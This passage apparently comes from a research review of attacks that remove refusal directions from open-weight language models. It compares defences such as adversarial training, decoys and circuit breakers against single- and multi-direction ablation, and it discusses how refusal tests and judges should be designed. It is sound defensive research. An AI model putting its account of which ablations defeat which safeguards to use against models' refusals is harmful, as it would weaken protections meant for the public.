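Anyone can download the weights of every model that these auditors edited or steered. Outsiders can test a closed model only through its inputs and outputs. *AgentHarm* tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral this way in its main experiments. Such tests can measure how often an unmodified closed model refuses, but not how often it would still refuse after someone removed a direction.

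Open models with several different architectures have refusal directions, so closed models plausibly have them too. But this is little evidence of how easily those directions could be removed, since ease of removal varied widely between successive releases from a single developer, and even between two methods applied to the same release. GPT-oss 120B is therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's closed models, which may differ from it in training as well as size.

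Removing refusal also has different consequences for open-weight and closed models. A developer that hosts a model can run separate filters on its inputs and outputs, which might still block an answer if steering or a clever prompt suppressed the model's refusal. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave these filters out. The audits therefore cover nearly all of an open-weight model's defences against its user, but perhaps only one layer of a closed model's.

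A closed model's developer has white-box access and could run every test in this section. For the results to be informative, the developer would need to report refusal before and after removal with the filters switched off, and then the share of harmful answers that the filters caught.

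## Trials of defences against activation attacks

People who download a model can run it without filters or run-time steering, so protection has to be built into the weights. Researchers have tried four ways of doing this: training models to refuse without the refusal direction, varying the refusals that models learn from, misleading attackers about where the direction lies, and disrupting models' representations of harmful content. Each trial is also an experiment on how refusal works, because researchers change how a model refuses and then repeat the attack.

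### Training without the refusal direction

Refusal-feature adversarial training suppresses the refusal direction while the model is learning to refuse, so the model has to find a way to refuse without it. Young cites a result for Llama 3 8B in which this training cut the success rate of ablation attacks from 53 to 10 per cent.

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested a published model trained this way. Attacks that removed one direction succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time, compared with 85.1 per cent on the ordinary Llama 3 8B. But the trained model answered only 60.4 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 94.8. Removing the first direction also lowered its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 7.37 to 2.46. Some of the apparent resistance is therefore broken output, which is poor evidence that the model has learned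 a second route to refusal.

Coalson and Hong extend the idea with ten rounds of training. In each round, they find a direction whose removal disables refusal, remove the span of that direction and all earlier ones, and train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts despite the removal. They also train it to answer 4,700 harmless prompts as it did before.

Coalson and Hong then estimated new directions for each finished model, one by difference in means and one with an optimiser, and ablated each separately. Attack success averaged 2.5 per cent across four models, compared with 75 per cent for the undefended models and between 5.5 and 22.4 per cent for four rival defences. The best rival trains models against small, deliberately harmful changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and does not specifically target refusal directions. It did slightly better than Coalson and Hong's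 method on Llama 3 8B (6.8 per cent against 8.5) and equally well on Gemma 2 2B, so nearly all of its deficit comes from Gemma 2 9B. However, it refused far too many harmless prompts. Its version of Llama 3 8B answered 18 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 92 per cent for Coalson and Hong's version and 98 per cent for the original model.

Their own method caused a larger drop in the share of XSTest prompts answered on other models, from 100 to 76 per cent on Gemma 2 9B and from 72 to 46 per cent on Llama 2 7B. The true drop could be larger still, because the test used only 50 prompts and the training had included 200 others from the same collection. Average accuracy on six general tests barely changed, falling from 63.4 to 62.9 per cent over five models.

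Coalson and Hong also removed all ten training directions at once from their version of Llama 3 8B, and attack success rose only from 0 to 1 per cent. In a comparison model, trained while suppressing only the latest direction in each round, removing all ten raised success to 97 per cent. That model also had several directions that could induce refusal when added, so having several such directions evidently does not guarantee that a model can still refuse when directions are removed.

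The fully trained model can refuse without any of the ten training directions, but this doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who removes ten others. Its training already included this removal, whereas an attacker would estimate new directions. Half of the ten are also almost absent from the model's activations, so removing them changes little. An attack using one newly optimised direction succeeded 17 per cent of the time on this model, more often than removing all ten training directions together. Coalson and Hong report no test that removed several newly estimated directions.

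The researchers also attacked the models by switching off sets of neurons associated with refusal. This succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time on three of four undefended models, which lost less than 8 per cent of their accuracy on ordinary tests. The attack could still pass that rate on the defended models, but only after they had lost about 19 per cent of their accuracy. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the defended Llama 3 8B still went on to give a harmful one more than 83 per cent of the time.

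A defence can appear less effective when someone else tests it. Young cites a cut in attack success of about 95 per cent for a defence that suppresses the refusal direction at random points during training. When Coalson and Hong ablated directions from a Llama 3 8B defended this way, they measured an attack success rate of 26.8 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent for the undefended model. This is a cut of 71 per cent, but their attacks may have differed from those behind the 95 per cent figure.

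A model can resist activation attacks without representing refusal in extra directions. Young cites a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved the representation of refusal to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional.

### Longer and more varied refusals

If most refusals in the training data open with the same apology, a model can learn one simple way to begin them. Some developers have therefore trained models on extended refusals, which spread the signal over more of the answer. Young reports that removing the refusal direction then lowered refusal by at most 10 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in models without this training, but gives no figure for any loss of performance in ordinary use.

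Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, varied the openings instead. The argument begins with a single training step. When a model learns to open its answer with token r, the step pushes its final activation in the direction

w_r − Σ p_k w_k, with the sum running over every token k.

Here w_k is the vector the model uses to score token k, and p_k is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal opens with "I", every push contains the same vector w_r, and the pushes tend to line up. Labunets argues that this concentrates refusal in very few directions.

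Stable rank measures how concentrated a set of vectors is:

stable rank = total squared length ÷ squared length along the best single direction.

Suppose there are four refusals, each represented by its opening word, with (1, 0) for "I" and (0, 1) for "Sorry". The total squared length is 4. If three refusals open with "I", the first axis accounts for 3 of the 4, so the stable rank is 4/3, or about 1.33. If two open with each word, it is 4/2 = 2, and if all four open with the same word, it is 1. With this representation, stable rank is the number of refusals divided by the number that share the most common opening. Ordinary rank, which only counts the dimensions in use, is 2 for both of the mixed sets.

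The largest share of the activations' total squared length that ablating one direction can remove is the reciprocal of their stable rank, which is 75 per cent at a stable rank of 1.33 and 50 per cent at 2. Labunets measured the activations of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on sets of 60 harmful prompts, relative to the average for harmless prompts. Their stable rank was about 1 to 3, so one direction held at least a third of the squared length and sometimes nearly all of it. That share may differ from the direction's share of the refusal signal, and Labunets cautions that stable rank doesn't measure how strongly a direction affects behaviour.

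In the main experiment, Labunets trained five copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and tested each copy at the first point in training where it refused at least 60 per cent of the questions. Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank and a smaller drop in refusal after ablation. Using the same questions for every copy rules out differences in topic as the explanation. However, the copies needed different numbers of steps to reach 60 per cent, and ablation worked best within a narrow stretch of training, so differences in the amount of training might explain the result.

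Labunets also took harmful prompts that the original model already refused and grouped them by how varied their refusals in the dataset were. The groups with more varied refusals had a higher stable rank and were slightly harder to attack. This is weaker evidence, because the model's own refusals varied much less than those in the dataset. The groups with more varied refusals may also simply have contained more varied requests.

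The experiment aimed to produce refusals of ordinary questions, so it provides little evidence of how much the defence would harm ordinary use. It also did not test attacks that remove several directions or steer with SAE features. This is a serious gap because spreading refusal over more directions should favour an attacker who removes several of them.

### Decoy directions

Muhamed and colleagues rewire a few little-used neurons instead of retraining the model's refusal. On harmful prompts, these neurons add a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction, so an attacker who computes a difference in means gets a direction that mostly reflects this decoy.

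A simplified example shows how a decoy can protect refusal and how it can fail. Suppose refusal adds (2, 0) to a harmful activation and the decoy adds (0, 10). The difference in means is (2, 10), or about (0.20, 0.98) when scaled to length one. If a later layer writes another (2, 0) of refusal without any decoy, ablating the estimated direction leaves 1.92 of the 2. But ablating it from (2, 10) leaves (0, 0), which removes the refusal too, because that activation contains refusal and decoy in the same proportion that the attacker measured.

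A large decoy at right angles to the refusal direction is therefore not enough to stop the attack. Random decoys lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1 to 72.3 per cent. The team reduced it to 1.8 per cent by training the model to keep refusing and by adjusting the decoys against a simulated attack until ablation hardly changed the model's output.

The decoys modestly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. The share of harmless XSTest requests answered fell from 94.8 to 91.6 per cent, the MMLU score from 68.1 to 66.8, and the MT-Bench score from 7.89 to 7.38. Also removing a direction associated with mistaken refusals raised the XSTest figure to 99.2 per cent. On five other models, decoys cut the success rate of ablation from a range of 66.5 to 90.7 per cent to 8 per cent or less. Each run took about two minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 1 to 15 hours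 for the rival defences. The comparison with rival defences somewhat favours the decoys, because the team tried 30 settings for decoys on each model but only three to five for each rival on the five other models.

The method also assumes that the attacker has no copy of the undefended model. Anyone can download the original Llama 3 8B, so a developer would have to add the decoys before release.

The success of decoys shows how much the attack depends on a good estimate of the refusal direction. It isn't evidence that refusal has many directions, because decoys leave the underlying refusal largely unchanged. Moving the refusal direction disrupts the estimate only temporarily. When Muhamed and colleagues rotated it, an attacker who estimated it again still succeeded 68 per cent of the time.

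### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, target harmful content instead of refusal. Developers train the model to disrupt the internal states that lead to a harmful answer. Removing refusal should then help an attacker little, because the answer would be incoherent.

Muhamed and colleagues found that attacks that removed one direction from a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers succeeded only 1.1 per cent of the time. The model still answered 95.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest requests and scored 7.73 on MT-Bench. Oddly, it gave harmful answers to 11.3 per cent of plain harmful requests, up from 3.8 per cent.

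Circuit breakers worked much less well on some other models. Removing one direction still succeeded 77.6 per cent of the time on Qwen3 8B, compared with 90.7 per cent without circuit breakers, and 65.0 per cent on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 66.5 per cent. On Mistral 7B with circuit breakers, it succeeded 35.2 per cent of the time. Piras and colleagues, who developed the self-organising-map method, had measured only 5.0 per cent using the ordinary direction on another Mistral 7B with circuit breakers. The two teams used different versions of the defended model and different judges, and either difference could explain the gap.

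Removing several directions raised the attack success rate on Piras and colleagues' model to 25.8 per cent. If circuit breakers work as intended, loss of refusal alone can't explain the increase. The extra directions may have carried the signal that triggers the circuit breakers.

### The best of 96 attempts

Other defences aim to stop attackers from removing refusal by fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried ablation on two of them, TAR and SEAM, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to keep refusing after them. SEAM makes fine-tuning on harmful data damage the model's general ability.

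The team made 96 versions of a single-direction edit to Llama 3.1 8B and counted a prompt as a success if any of the 96 edited models gave a harmful answer. Success rates across three sets of prompts were 85 to 97 per cent without a defence, 73 to 96 per cent with SEAM and 26 to 62 per cent with TAR. The TAR figure is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 26 to 77 per cent for the same test. Young cites higher figures than either table, with 79 to 98 per cent for defences of this kind and 99 per cent without one.

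Counting only the best of 96 attempts on each prompt can make a weak edit look powerful. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.98⁹⁶, or 86 per cent, of prompts. A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If the judge had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly calling each answer harmful, it would report a success on 62 per cent of prompts even if every attempt failed. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures overstate the effect.

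Kuo and colleagues also measured success with fewer attempts. Against SEAM, a randomly chosen edit worked on only 4 or 5 per cent of prompts. The edit that did best on separate validation prompts worked on 58, 84 and 8 per cent of the three collections. One well-chosen edit was therefore enough for most of the success on the first two collections, but the attacker needed several on the third, where five chosen edits reached 90 per cent. Against TAR, the best single edit worked on 6, 30 and 40 per cent, though the unedited model already gave harmful answers to 29 per cent of the last collection.

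These attempts show that a model can resist fine-tuning while its refusal still depends on a direction that an attacker can remove. None of them removed more than one direction, so they don't test multi-direction interventions. Adding ablation to the training objective lowered attack success by 10 to 20 per cent. Both fine-tuning defences tended to make the model worse at following ordinary instructions.

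### Several directions against a defended model

Muhamed and colleagues provide the fullest comparison of one direction with several on defended models. Their strongest run-time attack runs for up to eight rounds. Each round estimates a new direction from the activations that remain after all earlier directions are removed, then removes that one too. They also ran an automated search of 200 weight edits and reported the most successful. Each edit removes a single direction from a given weight matrix, so the search shows how well removing one direction can work when many edits are tried. The table gives success rates on Llama 3 8B. RepBend is another defence that reshapes a model's internal representations during training.

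| Defence | One direction | Best of 200 single-direction edits | Up to eight directions, worst case | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not given | 94.8% |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

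Every defence held against the removal of one direction but failed when up to eight were removed. Against circuit breakers, RepBend and decoys, removing several directions also succeeded 47 to 57 percentage points more often than the best of the 200 single-direction edits, so a lack of search effort seems unlikely to explain the advantage. Against refusal-feature adversarial training, however, a searched edit of a single direction succeeded 85.3 per cent of the time, almost as often as on the undefended model. This defence therefore seems to have made the direction harder to estimate or remove without making it unnecessary for refusal.

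The columns are not perfectly comparable. The figures for up to eight directions seem to come from one judge, Llama Guard 2, while the others average three judges. They also give the highest success rate over the eight rounds, which makes the attack look stronger, and the decoy figure comes from a version with eight groups of decoys instead of one. By the eighth round, the attack had damaged the four defended models considerably, and they scored between 4.0 and 6.2 on MT-Bench. All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the team did not report a control that removed equally prominent directions unrelated to refusal.

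The extra rounds may also help for different reasons. In a model trained to refuse by several routes, the attacker may have to block each one. In a model with decoys, the first rounds may just remove the decoys, making it possible to find one ordinary refusal direction. Researchers could distinguish these cases by restoring the directions removed in earlier rounds and removing only the last one. If the model still complied, one well-estimated direction would have been enough.

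Defending a model against the removal of several directions may leave it weaker against the removal of one. If the decoys have a fixed total strength B, k equally strong decoys can each have a strength of at most B/√k, so a total of 10 allows one decoy of strength 10 or four of strength 5. When Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of decoy groups from one to four, the success rate of attacks that removed one direction rose from 10 to 27 per cent, while that of attacks that removed sixteen fell from 5 to 2 per cent. Elsewhere in the paper, removing sixteen directions from a model with one group succeeded 39 per cent of the time, so the size of this trade-off is uncertain.

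The ranking of the defences also depends on the attack. Circuit breakers did best when the attack removed one direction and worst when it removed eight, while RepBend did best against the searched edits. Young cites earlier work showing that small changes to an attack can reverse claims about how durable a defence is. None of the attacks described here used SAE features, so these trials give no evidence about whether changing several features would break a defended model more or less often than removing several directions.

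## What a test of refusal should measure

A tester's definition of success can change which of two interventions appears to weaken refusal more. A steered model may stop refusing but write nonsense, or it may write a fluent answer that is wrong. The tester can't distinguish these outcomes with a single success rate.

### Refusal, coherence and harm

Suppose a tester tries two interventions on the same 100 harmful requests. (The numbers are invented.)

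| Outcome | One direction removed | Many features switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 35 | 10 |
| Incoherent answer | 5 | 40 |
| Coherent, harmful answer | 60 | 50 |

The feature set outscores the single direction 90 to 65 if every answer that isn't a refusal counts as a success, but scores lower, 50 to 60, if incoherent answers count as failures.

The stricter rule also has a drawback, because a low success rate can mean either that the model refused or that it produced nonsense. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Falcon 3 7B along random directions, harmful compliance peaked at 3 per cent and then fell as they steered harder. It fell because the model's answers had turned into nonsense, which the team counts as safe. Reporting refusals, harmful answers and nonsense separately avoids this problem.

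A coherent answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. In Young's audit of edited models, HarmBench's classifier labelled only 75 per cent of the larger models' non-refusals as harmful. Incoherence explains little of the other 25 per cent, since at most 0.6 per cent of any model's answers were empty, repetitive or unprintable. But about two-thirds of the non-refusals hit the length limit, so the classifier often judged unfinished answers.

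### How far judges agree with people

People rarely read all the answers in these studies, so the results are only as good as the judge. The usual measure of agreement between a judge and a person is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

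Suppose a person and a judge each label 80 of 100 answers as refusals, and their labels match on 80 of the 100 answers. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each had labelled half of the answers as refusals, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same 80 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

Young cites a study that compared several judges with human labels. Kappa was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges. A judge can agree with people on 80% of answers and still have a kappa as low as that of keyword matching.

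Keyword matching may work reasonably well on unedited models but not on edited ones. In another study that Young cites, keyword counts on six unmodified models came within 0.2 to 5.5 points of a GPT-4 judge's. In Young's own data, keyword matching and WildGuard disagreed on 8 per cent of the answers from ten unedited models (a kappa of 0.73) and on 28 per cent of those from 32 edited versions of the larger models (a kappa of 0.40). The edited models' answers were more evenly split between refusals and non-refusals, which by itself would tend to raise kappa, so the lower kappa reflects a real increase in disagreement.

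Much of the disagreement between keyword matching and WildGuard seems to come from disclaimers. An edited model may comply and then add a warning near the end, which keyword matching counts as a refusal. Across eight edited models published by other people, keyword matching on the full answers found refusals on 22.9 per cent of harmful prompts, while WildGuard found them on 6.4 per cent.

Reading only the first 100 tokens removed the keyword count's bias on average. Its average over 42 edited models was then within half a point of WildGuard's. For individual models, the two still differed by an average of 7 points, with the keyword count sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

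Errors that vary like this distort a comparison more than errors that affect every intervention equally, which shrink the difference between two interventions but don't change their order. Suppose one intervention produces 60 harmful answers and another produces 50, and the judge detects 70 per cent of the first set and 90 per cent of the second. The judge will count 42 and 45, so the weaker intervention will appear stronger.

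A second automatic judge helps, but less than the agreement figures suggest. Two language-model judges had a kappa of 0.82 on Young's edited models, but they could be making the same mistakes. Young points out that WildGuard has not been validated against human labels on edited models, and the audit had no human check either. For each pair of releases, Young recommends having people label 100 answers on which the automatic measures disagree and 50 on which they agree. If the error rate among the disagreements were about 10 per cent, 100 labels would estimate it to within roughly 6 points.

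### The jailbreak tax

Judging whether a harmful answer would actually help someone takes expertise that neither a typical tester nor a language model can be assumed to have. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse ordinary biology or mathematics questions, either by instruction or by fine-tuning, and then attacked the models and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that an attack destroys:

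tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy.

The accuracy after the attack covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect the tax.

The eight attacks tested varied widely in how much they reduced the accuracy of the model's answers. The worst reduced it by up to 92 per cent, while fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved it. How often an attack got an answer had no clear relation to how much accuracy was lost, so a success rate is little guide to how useful the answers are.

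An attack with a much lower success rate can yield more correct answers if its tax is also lower. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model normally gets 80 per cent of questions right. One attack makes the model answer 90 questions out of 100 but has a tax of 50 per cent, so the model gets 40 per cent of those right, or 36 questions. Another makes it answer only 50 questions but has no tax, so it gets 80 per cent of those right, or 40 questions.

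Removing refusal also can't give a model an ability it lacks. Young cites a study in which removing a single vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised a score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another study Young cites, edited code-writing models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

It is less clear whether stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend in Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found one in Anthropic's Claude models. Across 28 prompt attacks and five scientific tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 per cent at its maximum thinking effort. The attacks may partly explain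 the difference, because most of them encoded the request and weaker models often failed to decode it. Zhu and colleagues also used the best of ten ways of asking each question, as a determined attacker might, and their results cover only one family of models.

The loss in performance seems to be larger when a task takes more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured an average loss across all the Claude models of 21.8 per cent on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on the one that demanded the least. In a preliminary test on an agent task, the average loss was 40 per cent, even for a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful.

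Other results on agents suggest a much smaller loss of ability. *AgentHarm* found little loss, though Nikolić and colleagues note that it used only one attack. Siu and colleagues found that agents largely kept their knowledge and tool-calling accuracy after losing their refusal direction.

These findings are compatible if the tax comes mostly from the prompt. A model under a prompt attack has to decode a message or play a part while it works on the task, whereas ablation leaves the request unchanged. We therefore expect removing one direction to reduce performance only slightly. Heavier interventions may reduce it more, since removing eight directions from defended models considerably lowered their conversation scores. Neither of the two tax studies tested activation steering, so the tax on multi-direction and multi-feature interventions is unknown.

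Nikolić and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when an attack gets past its refusals. They reworded school mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training made it refuse most of them. They kept only problems that the model could solve when the same wording featured unicorns and other harmless oddities, which rules out strange phrasing as the reason for a wrong answer. Some attacks got an answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent.

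Testers could give the same kind of problems to an open model, once with one direction removed, once with several removed, and once with a set of SAE features switched off. This would show how much each intervention lowers the model's performance, without producing anything dangerous. Using the model's own safety refusals matters because Wang and colleagues found that directions for safety refusals were of little use against refusals that a model had been instructed to give.

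### Quick measures of damage

Ability tests are slow, so a search for the best edit usually limits damage with a quicker measure. Young, for example, caps how much an edit can change the first token of answers to harmless prompts.

This was a poor safeguard. Across 56 edited models, the change in the first token had a correlation of −0.03 with the change in ability. A measure that covered whole answers correlated more strongly, at −0.48, but left most of the variation unexplained.

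The edit that reduced ability the most in the study met the first-token limit. It was the corrected version of the refined single-direction edit, applied to Gemma 4 31B. The correction cut the remaining refusal from 40.4 to 20.5 per cent, but the edited model's average score on five ability tests was 21.4 points below the original's, and its score on one set of programming problems was 53 points lower.

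### Do white-box results predict prompt attacks?

Most people who attack a model can only type prompts. Steering results can help us understand those attacks if prompts and steering weaken refusal in the same way, and there is some evidence that they do. Coalson and Hong ran six prompt attacks on four undefended models. All six usually lowered the activations' similarity to the refusal direction, by as much as 83 per cent.

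Coalson and Hong also tested whether this drop mattered, using a version of Gemma 2 9B that had extra training in recovering from harmful openings. One prompt attack, which scrambles the request, succeeded 82 per cent of the time on this model, as often as on the original. The attack lowered activation along the refusal direction by 96.4 per cent. When they restored the direction while the model was answering, the attack's success rate fell to zero. When they instead added a random vector of the same length, the attack still succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

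The random vector makes this a strong result because it shows that not just any disturbance of that size would have stopped the attack. The attack evidently couldn't succeed with the refusal direction restored. But adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse almost anything, including harmless requests, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack worked only by lowering that direction.

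The researchers also found that removing the ordinary refusal direction from the same model made plain harmful requests succeed only 42.5 per cent of the time, and removing an optimised direction 22.5 per cent. The prompt attack succeeded about twice as often as requests did with the ordinary direction removed, so it probably weakened refusal in some other way too, perhaps by making the request harder to recognise as harmful. The restoration experiment also covers only one attack on one model, which the researchers examined because its defence had failed so completely.

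If prompts and steering always exploited the same weakness, a model that resisted one should resist the other. The table uses Coalson and Hong's figures to compare four models before and after latent adversarial training. This rival defence trains a model to behave safely while its activations are pushed towards harmful answers. Each figure is an average success rate, either over six prompt attacks or over two steering attacks that each remove one refusal direction, estimated in a different way.

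| Model | Undefended, prompts | Undefended, direction removed | Defended, prompts | Defended, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 65.0% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 92.5% | 2.0% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 92.0% | 3.3% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 52.0% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The defence made both kinds of attack less successful on every model, so the two are related, but a model's resistance to one is a poor guide to its resistance to the other. Before the defence, Llama 3 8B was the hardest of the four models to attack with prompts and, narrowly, the easiest to attack by removing a direction, while Gemma 2 9B was the opposite. After the defence, prompts rarely worked on any of them, but removing a direction worked anywhere from almost never to nearly half the time, depending on the model.

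A model can also pass the white-box test but remain vulnerable to prompt-based attacks. On Gemma 2 9B with Coalson and Hong's defence, removing either refusal direction never succeeded, but the attack that scrambles requests succeeded 21.5 per cent of the time.

Testers therefore need both prompt-based attacks and attacks on a model's internals. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues argue for including the second kind in evaluations. For an open-weight model, such attacks directly test what a user could do. For a closed model, they can reveal a weakness that no one has yet found a prompt to exploit, but these results give no reliable way to convert a white-box success rate into a success rate for prompts. Young adds that tampering attacks must be strong and well tuned to come close to a model's worst-case behaviour, so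 a single weak attempt may be falsely reassuring.

### A fair comparison of combined and targeted interventions

A fair comparison has to give both interventions the same search effort. Piras and colleagues searched much longer for sets of directions than for single ones, so part of the sets' advantage is hard to interpret. Matching the number of trials could still put sets at a disadvantage, because they have far more possible combinations and may take longer to find. In Young's study, 34 of the 42 main searches had reached their final refusal count by trial 75 of 100, and the other eight were still improving. Plotting success against the number of trials would show whether one method finds better edits or just finds good ones sooner.

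The interventions should also be compared at equal damage. Gemma 4 31B's lost programming ability shows why testers need to measure that damage with ability tests. Testing at only one permitted level of damage isn't enough. Young compared how well the optimised edit and the direction-based edits held up on newer releases, using different limits on how much each edit could change the model. In three of the four larger pairs, which kind held up better depended on the limit. This check used keyword counts on the development prompts, so it only suggests that the comparison may be sensitive to the limit. Testers should compare the interventions at several levels of lost ability, including the jailbreak tax.

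A random control shows how much of an effect comes simply from disturbing the model. Without one, Korznikov and colleagues could have attributed to SAE features an effect that random vectors produced just as often. The control has to match the real intervention in size as well as number. Coalson and Hong's random vector did, but Winninger's random directions probably didn't.

The test prompts must be different from those used to choose the intervention. Prakash and colleagues didn't separate the two, so their success rates are little evidence of how well the intervention works on new requests. Even when the prompts are separate, the method that does best in development may not do best in testing. Young compared methods on 12 combinations of model and random seed, and the method that did best on the development prompts also did best on the test prompts in only seven. The test prompts should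 also come from several sources, since Young's verdict on the newer Gemma changed with the source.

Several judges should score the same answers, because the two that Xiong and colleagues used disagreed widely even about an unmodified model's answers. People should also label a separate sample of answers from each intervention, because a judge that is accurate on one intervention may be inaccurate on another.

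Studies neglect repeating the search more often than any other requirement. In Young's repeats on two small models, the refusal remaining after a single search had a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. If each of two methods gets m searches, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 9.2 × √(2/m). With one search per method, two standard errors come to 26 points, which is Young's threshold. Getting below 10 points takes seven searches per method. Seven direction-based searches on a larger model would take about two hours at Young's speed, which is practical, though results on larger models may vary by a different amount.

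Testers should report the best attack as well as the average. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the most effective SAE feature broke refusal far more often than the average one, and an attacker would look for it. But counting the best of many attempts on every prompt, as Kuo and colleagues did, makes weak edits look more effective than they are. It is fairer to choose the best attack on one set of prompts and measure it on another, with the same number of attempts for each method.

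A test of whether a second direction adds anything could meet all these requirements with three conditions:

- the best single direction alone
- that direction plus a second one chosen to suppress refusal
- that direction plus an unrelated one that is equally prominent in the activations.

If the chosen second direction produced more answers that were both coherent and harmful than the unrelated one did, and both reduced the model's abilities by the same amount, the gain would have to come from what the chosen direction does in the model. If both extra directions helped equally, disruption would be the more likely cause. The same design would work for SAE features, with a matched set of unrelated features as the control.
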